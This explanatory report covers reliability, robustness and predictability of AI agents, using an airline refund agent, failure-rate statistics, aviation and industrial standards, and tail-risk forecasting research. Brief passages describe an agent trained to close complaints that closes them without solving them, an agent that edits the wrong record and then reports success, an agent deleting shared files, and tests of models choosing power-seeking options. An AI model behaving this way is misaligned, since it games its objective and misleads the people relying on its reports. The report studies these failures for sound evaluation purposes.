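# Predictability, reliability and robustness as priorities in deploying AI systems

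## What predictability, reliability and robustness mean

Reliability, robustness and predictability describe how far people can depend on an AI system, which is distinct from how capable it is. A reliable system keeps doing its job under stated conditions, and a robust one keeps doing it when those conditions change. A system is predictable if people, or the system itself, can tell in advance where it will succeed and fail. Engineers developed most of these ideas for aircraft, nuclear plants and computer networks, and researchers now apply them to AI systems that act with little supervision.

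Most of those systems rest on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition of the term. OpenAI stresses that an agent works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. Researchers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. A run is one complete attempt at one task. Researchers usually measure capability, meaning what the system can do, by the average success rate across the tasks.

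### Two agents with the same score

Two customer-service agents for an airline could each succeed on 80% of requests but fail in different ways. One might fail on every booking for more than one passenger, which make up a fifth of requests, and on nothing else. The other might fail at random, so that any request has a one-in-five chance of failing, even if the same request succeeded earlier that day. Both agents would score about the same on a benchmark that runs each task once.

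The airline can work around the fixed weakness. Once testing shows that the agent fails on group bookings, staff can take those and leave the agent the rest, which it handles correctly. This does not work for the random agent, because whichever fifth of the requests staff take over, it still gets one in five of the remainder wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and add the condition that the failures must fall on a set of tasks that someone can identify.

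Running every task several times shows the difference. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

| | Fails on the same fifth | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Success rate after staff take over one fifth of requests | 100% | 80% |

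The random agent almost always succeeds at least once in five tries. That is useful where a person or a program can easily check each result and throw away the bad ones. It is much less useful for refunds, because the airline may not get back money it refunds by mistake.

### The classical definition of reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its intended job without failure, over a stated period and under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on managing AI risk, uses a very similar definition from an international standard. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition requires engineers to agree on what counts as a failure. Engineers must also know the mix of demands the system will face, because its failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. Finally, they must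 state the operating conditions, meaning the tasks, users, tools and surroundings for which the reliability claim holds.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analyse reports from companies that test self-driving cars in California. These reports make it possible to specify the failure, the operating conditions and the demands on the system. The failure is an exit from autonomous mode, the conditions are test driving on public roads between December 2017 and November 2019, and recorded mileage stands in for the demands on the cars. The data cover 479 exits by the cars of four companies. Calculating a failure rate requires the mileage as well as the number of exits, and the companies rank differently by number of exits than by exits per mile.

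For a general-purpose agent, Rabanser and colleagues argue, none of the three requirements is yet in place.

Failure is the hardest term to define. Suppose an airline's AI agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered the booking number. A benchmark that checks only the final booking would count this as a success, but an impostor who guessed a booking number could have got through the same way. Pan and colleagues therefore want the definition of failure to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, including unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They would also count it as a success when an agent detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the matter to a person. Their rule that a correct answer after unsound reasoning is still a failure is more debatable. As they acknowledge, the reasoning a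 model writes out may be invented afterwards, which would make it poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

How often an agent succeeds depends on the mix of demands it meets. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones. It succeeds 90.5% of the time if nine requests in ten are simple, but only 72.5% of the time if half are. A general-purpose agent may meet any web page, any tool and any instruction that a user can put into words, and nobody has listed or counted those demands. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, gives the example of a personal-finance assistant, which might give bad financial advice, as one would expect, but in theory might also design a virus on request or help a hacker get into company files.

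Operating conditions change as suppliers alter their data formats, companies rewrite their policies, and users pick up new habits. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. In their view, evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its document collection changes, and the deployer must then retest whatever the change affects.

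Rabanser and colleagues respond by measuring behaviour they can observe now, and leave the formal probability until the field has agreed on its terms. Pan and colleagues keep the classical definition, and require every claim of reliability to come with its definition of failure, its operating conditions and its evidence. The two approaches differ less than they appear to. Nobody can state the reliability of a general-purpose model as such, but an airline that uses the model only for refunds, with fixed tools and a year of past requests on file, can meet all three requirements and estimate the agent's reliability in that job, though the estimate holds only until something changes.

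### Consistency, robustness and severity

A single probability, even where someone can estimate it, leaves out much that a deployer needs to know. Several narrower terms fill the gap.

Consistency means giving the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when a task is repeated. An agent is inconsistent in its results if it approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, with the same customer and policy. Costs can also vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request, which makes budgeting very difficult. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good, since an agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent. Some tasks also don't call for consistency. People use a brainstorming tool, for example, because they want something different each time.

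A system is robust if it maintains its performance when the wording of requests, its tools, its data or its surroundings change, or when someone attacks it. An AI travel agent that books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" is not robust. Neither is one that misreads a departure time because the flight database changed its date format. Robustness is judged against the system's own performance before the change, so a mediocre agent can be entirely robust.

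Writers disagree about whether robustness includes resistance to attacks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which supplies the standard vocabulary for dependable computing, defines robustness as dependability despite external faults and counts attacks among those faults. NIST treats resistance to attack mainly under security, and Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements. To interpret a claim that a system is "robust", a reader therefore needs to know what the testers changed and whether any of them tried to break the system.

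Severity is how much harm a failure does, which is separate from how often failures happen. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents, both with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. On a scale from Avižienis and colleagues, a failure is minor if its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater.

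A simple way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply the chance of a failure by the average harm when one occurs. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks at a cost of $10 loses an average of 10 cents a task. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks at a cost of $100,000 fails less often but loses an average of $10 a task. Even this average can mislead when a single failure would ruin the business. Avižienis and colleagues therefore define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept.

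*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system safety response to the first International AI Safety Report, argues that reliability and safety are related but not the same. An agent that dependably carries out a dangerous instruction is reliable but unsafe. Refusing every request may make an agent safe, but it also makes the agent useless.

### Two senses of predictability

Researchers use "predictability" for both a system's ability to signal that it may be about to fail and an outsider's ability to predict where it will fail, whether or not the system gives any sign.

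Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean a system's own ability to predict whether it will succeed. They judge it by the calibration and discrimination of the confidence that an agent reports. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. An agent should get about 80% of tasks right when it assigns them 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates the tasks the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so a supervisor cannot use its confidence to decide which results to check.

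*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers predictability from the viewpoint of an outside observer. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, another does worse as fog thickens, and the performance of two others depends on a combination of both. The last two follow no simple pattern. A driver could use any of the first four sensibly by checking the map and the weather before setting out. Either a person or a separate program can make this forecast before the system does anything.

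Foreseeability in this sense depends on the forecaster as well as the system. The paper fixes a set of available forecasting methods and measures a system's unpredictability by the average error of the best one. Suppose the error for the two airline agents is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. The best forecast for the random agent is 0.8 every time, which gives an average error of 0.16. For the agent that fails on group bookings, the error is zero if the forecaster knows about that weakness and can see how many passengers the booking covers. A forecaster who lacks either piece of information can do no better than 0.8 every time, and the average error is again 0.16.

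If a deployer can predict the conditions under which a fragile system will work, they can make up for its lack of robustness by using it only under those conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a forecaster can expect valid results. The paper also points out that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Predictability is therefore worth having only if the system also succeeds reasonably often.

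The outsider's problem is greater with an entirely new model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and tests before release often fail to predict how a system will behave in real use.

### Capability and alignment

A system that never makes a mistake is also reliable, because it is consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. When a system does make mistakes, its capability doesn't determine its reliability, as with the two airline agents.

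Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the goals that people intend. Definitions differ on whose goals count, and on whether they include a user's instructions, preferences or deeper values. The properties above do not establish whether a system is aligned. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what the user wants. For example, suppose a support agent was rewarded in training for closing complaints. It might close every complaint without solving any, however the customer words it, and correctly predict that it will do so. Its dependability makes matters worse, because a less consistent agent might sometimes solve the customer's problem.

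Whether that agent counts as reliable depends on the definition of failure. If the specification requires only that complaints be closed, the agent has never failed. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a service meets a specification that did not properly describe the job. A broad enough definition of failure would therefore include misalignment, but only where someone has noticed that the goal is wrong. Reliability tests check a system against a standard that people have already written down, so someone still has to ask whether it is the right standard.

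*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance. A broader version of this claim is that developers should secure predictability, consistency, robustness and limits on the severity of failures before they pursue further gains in capability.

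## Setting a target failure rate and testing enough to show it is met

A company that wants to deploy an agent has to decide what failure rate it can accept, and then find out whether the agent fails less often than that. Choosing the target is mostly a matter of business and legal judgement, but checking it requires statistical testing, which a company can do for a target of one failure in a thousand but not for one in a billion.

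### A target for a refund agent

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle 100,000 refund requests a year. The airline starts by listing what counts as a failure. The list should include paying a refund that the fare rules don't allow, refusing one that they do, paying the wrong person, showing one passenger's details to another, skipping the identity check and misstating the airline's policy.

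An AI agent's false statement can cost a company money even if the agent makes no payments. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, cites the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents produce. This slightly overstates a small-claims ruling, which does not bind other courts, but an airline would be taking a risk if it assumed they would rule differently.

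Handing a difficult request to staff should count as a success, as Pan and colleagues propose. The airline also needs to limit how often this happens, because an agent that handed over every request would otherwise have a perfect record.

The airline then sets the operating conditions. The agent might take only requests in English, through the website's chat window, for refunds of up to $500 on bookings that customers made directly with the airline. Staff would handle all other requests. The airline would also specify the version of the model, the tools and the fare rules in force. Each restriction narrows the range of requests that the airline has to test, and the failure rate it measures holds only within that range.

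The airline then grades failures by severity and sets a tolerable rate for each grade. It can do this by working backwards from what it could bear in a year. Suppose it settles on these figures:

| Grade | Example | Tolerable rate | Failures a year | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The refund is a few dollars out | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $5 |
| Major | The agent refuses a refund that the airline owes | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $300 |
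| Severe | The agent pays an impostor and reveals a passenger's passport details | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $50,000 |

At these rates, failures would cost $85,000 a year, or 85 cents a request. The airline can compare that with its savings on staff time and the current cost of staff mistakes. The number of failures depends as much on the number of requests as on the failure rate. With the same agent, a tour operator handling 1,000 refund requests a year would have one severe failure a century, while a booking site handling 10 million would have 100 a year.

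These rates apply to the service as a whole, so the last step is to work out what error rate the agent itself must meet. If staff check every refund before paying it and catch nine in ten of the severe errors, the agent can make a severe error once in 10,000 requests and the service still meets its target. If nobody checks, the agent's own rate has to be one in 100,000. The airline would need to measure how many errors its staff catch, since people who have approved hundreds of correct refunds in a row may stop reading them closely.

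Princeton University's submission calls these two arrangements augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, and automation, where the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. Princeton University suggests a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% for automation in critical infrastructure or where public safety is at stake. In March 2026, its researchers judged that no agent came close to that rate.

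### Why averages hide rare disasters

The 85 cents a request measures risk as engineers usually define it, the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues use the same idea in a safety score for agents. They set rules for an agent, such as not exposing personal data, and use a language model to check each run for violations. Each run with a violation is weighted by its most severe one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average weight of those runs.

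An agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and does catastrophic harm on the other 1% gets a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent that commits a trivial violation on 4% of tasks and never does anything worse gets 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. Because the score doesn't distinguish between these agents, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

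Part of the trouble is that this scale counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, whereas a severe failure in the airline's table costs 10,000 times as much as a minor one. Using dollar figures corrects for that, but a small trial can then understate the average loss. Suppose the airline tests its agent on 5,000 requests, and the agent's true rate of severe failures is one in 100,000. There is about a 95% chance that the airline sees no severe failures, in which case it would most likely record an average loss of around 35 cents a request and conclude that the agent is much cheaper to run than it is. Setting a separate limit for each grade of failure at least makes it obvious that the trial produced almost no evidence about severe ones.

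### Targets in aviation and industrial control

Older industries set a separate limit for each grade of failure severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, where catastrophic normally means losing the aircraft and many of the people on board. Its guidance allows a hazardous failure, the next grade down, about once in 10 million flight hours, and a major failure, the grade below that, about once in 100,000.

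IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies to functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers decide how much the function has to reduce the risk, and this determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) it must reach. The standard has one scale for functions that rarely have to act and another for those that work continuously.

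| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure each time a rarely used function has to act | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

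Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below one in 100,000, but that figure is the strict end of the SIL 4 range for rarely used functions.

The levels govern both the failure rate and the development process, which must be more rigorous at higher levels. Princeton University would like NIST to produce something comparable for AI agents, with different requirements for, say, healthcare and customer service.

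### What the EU AI Act and NIST require

Official rules on AI currently let developers choose the target failure rate. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later learning.

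None of these rules apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The EU postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

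One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards in May 2023, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the subjects. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the European Parliament counted one harmonised standard, on quality management.

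Accuracy and robustness are further behind. An earlier draft covered both, and the Serbian standards body ISS lists 6 January 2026 as the end of its comment period. Accuracy now has its own draft, which applies to every sector according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards body DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project in its register entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*. With about a year left before the first deadline, developers of high-risk systems therefore have no agreed method for deciding what level of accuracy or robustness is "appropriate". The airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III does not include refunds among its listed uses.

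NIST's voluntary guidance lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as the basis for the others. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. "Reliable" has its classical engineering meaning. NIST also says that accuracy figures should always come with details of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected use. Like Article 15, the guidance sets no threshold. Under this guidance, a claim about an agent needs a stated use and evidence for that use, and the amount of evidence depends on the target failure rate.

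### How many clean runs a target needs

Suppose the agent fails on any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. A tester can therefore look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

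(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without failing, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n runs. About 3,000 runs without a failure therefore support a claim that the agent fails no more than once in 1,000 runs.

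If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs to support the same claim, or about 6,300 if two fail. The figure for one failure follows from the chance of at most one failure in n runs, which is roughly e^(−np) × (1 + np) and falls to 5% when np is about 4.7. To show that a system meets the targets in the airline's table, the tester needs about 300 runs without a minor failure, 3,000 without a major one and 300,000 without a severe one.

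An agent has to be much better than the target to pass such a test reliably. One that has a major failure once in 2,000 runs is twice as good as the airline requires, yet it would complete 3,000 runs without a major failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail less than once in 58,000 runs. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. If the airline runs 10,000 requests and accepts up to four major failures, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has only a 3% chance of passing, while one that fails once in 2,000 has a 44% chance.

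The airline has to set the length of the test and the number of permitted failures in advance. Suppose it tests an agent, finds a failure, changes the instructions and tests again until some version completes 3,000 runs without failing. Even if every version fails once in 1,000 runs on average, about one in twenty will pass by luck. Repairing the agent also resets the count, because the earlier clean runs tested a different system.

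Running 30 requests 100 times each produces 3,000 runs but not 3,000 independent tests, because the repeats show very little about requests outside the 30. If the agent always fails on group bookings and the test contains none, repetition will not expose the weakness. The airline should therefore draw its test requests at random from real ones, in the proportions in which customers send them. Repeating each request tests whether the agent does the same thing every time, which pass^k measures.

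The number of test runs needed also depends on how reliably the checker catches failures. If it misses half of them, 3,000 runs with no detected failures support only the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 500.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Demonstrating that a system meets the FAA's target of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. One flight computer running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 running in parallel would need 34 years.

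At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a slightly harder case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Someone testing 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. They then considered several ways around the problem.

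One way to estimate when a program will meet its target failure rate is to fix bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

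Another way to avoid a long test is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that showing the failures are independent would take a test just as long as the one being avoided. Evidence from less reliable programs counts against independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. A company that uses one language model to check another has the same problem, because both models may misread the same request.

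Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be run much faster in testing than in real use. These can be tested to very low failure rates. For a system that receives one input a month, they calculated an expected test time of 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because they were concerned with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second.

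The airline can test its refund agent by replaying old requests against a copy of its booking system, thousands at a time, so calendar time is hardly an obstacle. But showing that severe failures happen no more than once in 100,000 requests takes 300,000 runs without one. That is three years' worth of real requests, and the fare rules will have changed over that period. Someone also has to check the results, which takes 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

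Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, to accept a less demanding target or to give up on proving by experiment that the target is met. Aviation regulators take the second option. For flight software, they require a development process whose rigour matches how severe a failure would be, and an analysis of how failures could combine, rather than a measured failure rate. This works less well for a language model, because no engineer wrote its behaviour line by line or can trace it back to a specification. The airline may do better to make severe failures impossible, for instance by giving the agent no access to passport details, than to try to show that they are rare.

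### Driving as a test case

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. US roads then typically had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to cover without a single death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish whether the cars were this safe before they went on sale.

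Measuring the rate of less severe failures takes far less driving, because they are more common. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has used such failures to compare its cars with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took human crash rates from police reports and mileage records for the same areas, and adjusted them for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and for injury crashes not reported to the police. Compared with these rates, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. Waymo later extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

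Differences of that size are hard to explain away, and US rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can check the count. The human crash rate is less certain because it relies on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. It also averages over all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars without modern safety features, so a sober driver in a new car is a tougher standard. The results apply to streets in a few cities with little snow, and they pool miles from several software versions.

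At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so that study could hardly have detected a difference in the death rate in either direction. Even 127 million miles is less than half of RAND's 275 million.

Waymo could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because governments have counted human crashes and miles for decades. Few companies have similar records for office work. An airline that wants to know whether its AI agent fails less often than its staff would first have to audit a sample of refunds that staff handled, using the same definition of failure it uses for the agent.

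### Extrapolating from the worst test results

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, so it treats a request that the agent handled easily the same as one that it nearly got wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a model produces an unwanted behaviour in response. A request that looks harmless after one run may go wrong once in 1,000 runs. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these top probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

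The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores in the test and plots each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that for many kinds of data the points for the highest scores will lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for requests rarer than any in the test.

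Suppose the airline finds that the worst request in 100 leads to a wrongful payment once in 10,000 runs, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 runs. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are about −9.2 and −6.9, so the second is three quarters of the first. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by three quarters again. The worst request in 10,000 should then go wrong about once in 180 runs, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50. The airline would get this warning even though running each test request once might have produced no wrongful payments.

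Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write up to 100,000 such requests, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst in 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes and models, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

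The team also studied ordinary use, which is closer to the airline's situation. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that cast Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave it multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as seeking more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Choosing between two written options is very different from operating a payment system. Jones and colleagues partly concede this, noting that models may behave differently on open-ended requests.

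Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by using the probability that the model assigned to one specific harmful sentence. An agent can make a wrongful payment in many ways, so the airline would have to run each request many times instead.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful output for a single request with fewer samples. The researchers steer the model towards the harmful behaviour so that it happens often, then reduce each output's weight to correct for the steering. For example, an output that steering makes 1,000 times as likely counts for a thousandth. These estimates could supply the input that the forecasting method needs, though the experiments concern harmful text rather than agents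 that act through tools.

The forecasts rest on strong assumptions. The most important is that test requests come from the same mix as those in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes, and they point out that users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it. The method also assumes that the ten worst requests in the test already lie on the straight part of the curve. If the agent goes badly wrong on group bookings and the airline's sample contains none, the forecast will be wrong. The forecasts come without margins of error, and the researchers checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

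A high forecast is therefore more useful to the airline than a low one. It identifies particular requests that staff can examine before launch, and any problems they find are worth fixing even if the forecast is ten times too high. A low forecast would be a weak reason to let the agent make payments unattended, because if it were ten times too low, the airline could have ten severe failures a year instead of the one forecast.

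## Testing whether the system gives the same result twice

Running each request once measures how often an agent fails, but it doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same request the same way again. To find that out, the airline has to run each request several times under identical conditions and compare the results.

A single recorded success can overstate how reliably an agent performs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers five runs of each of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of 180 recorded successes, 68 moved to a different score band across the five runs, and for every model the recorded successes were better on average than the repeats. This gap would be expected when successes are singled out, because an agent that got lucky once will usually be less lucky the next time.

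### Running the same task several times

The airline first holds constant everything it controls: the wording of the request, the model version, its instructions, its tools and its settings. It also has to restore the booking system before each run. Otherwise the refund would already be paid by the second run, and the agent would be right to refuse it. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave every run its own copy of the database for this reason. Their benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and they ran each task 20 times.

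The results of a consistency test depend partly on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random, and temperature controls how often it picks the less probable ones. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, to measure the variation that remains without random sampling. They warn that an agent may need a higher temperature to perform best, in which case their results overstate its consistency. The airline can simply test at the settings it will use with customers.

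For each run, the tester records the outcome, the sequence of actions, and the time and money spent. The tester should determine the outcome by checking the state of the booking system rather than the agent's closing message. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. For example, an agent may update the wrong record and then report that it has finished.

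### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, the two measures for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester doesn't know p, only that c of n runs succeeded. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, and gave an estimate for it:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

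C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the estimate is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 56 of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Another method is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which would give 0.8^5, or 0.33. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compares the two methods, and only the first is right on average. The second is too high because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. For a task that an agent solves 60% of the time, the true pass^5 is 0.08, but the second method gives an average of 0.19 from five runs.

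The tester also has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent solves the same 60% of tasks on every run and never solves the rest. Its pass^5 is 0.60. Someone who pooled all the runs into one success rate and raised it to the fifth power would get 0.08.

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent tests, so the margin of error depends mostly on the number of tasks. Li and colleagues recorded 10,140 runs of Claude Opus 5 on their 507 tasks, with an average success rate of 66.5%. They calculated a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 if all the runs had been independent. GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%, so the test can't show which model is better overall.

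pass^k is not the share of customers that an agent will satisfy. Most customers ask for a given refund once, so the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate. Consistency matters to the airline for other reasons. If two passengers in the same position get different answers, Rabanser and colleagues point out, the company may face reputational damage and legal liability. Customers can also exploit inconsistency by asking again. An agent that correctly refuses an ineligible refund nine times in ten has a 65% chance of approving it at least once in ten attempts.

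### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that allows only one correct outcome under the company's policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of the shop's tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

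Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero but left the simulated customer's at one, so the customer's wording varied from run to run. Their pass^k therefore combines the agent's own variation with its sensitivity to wording. To separate the two, a tester would need to replay identical customer messages.

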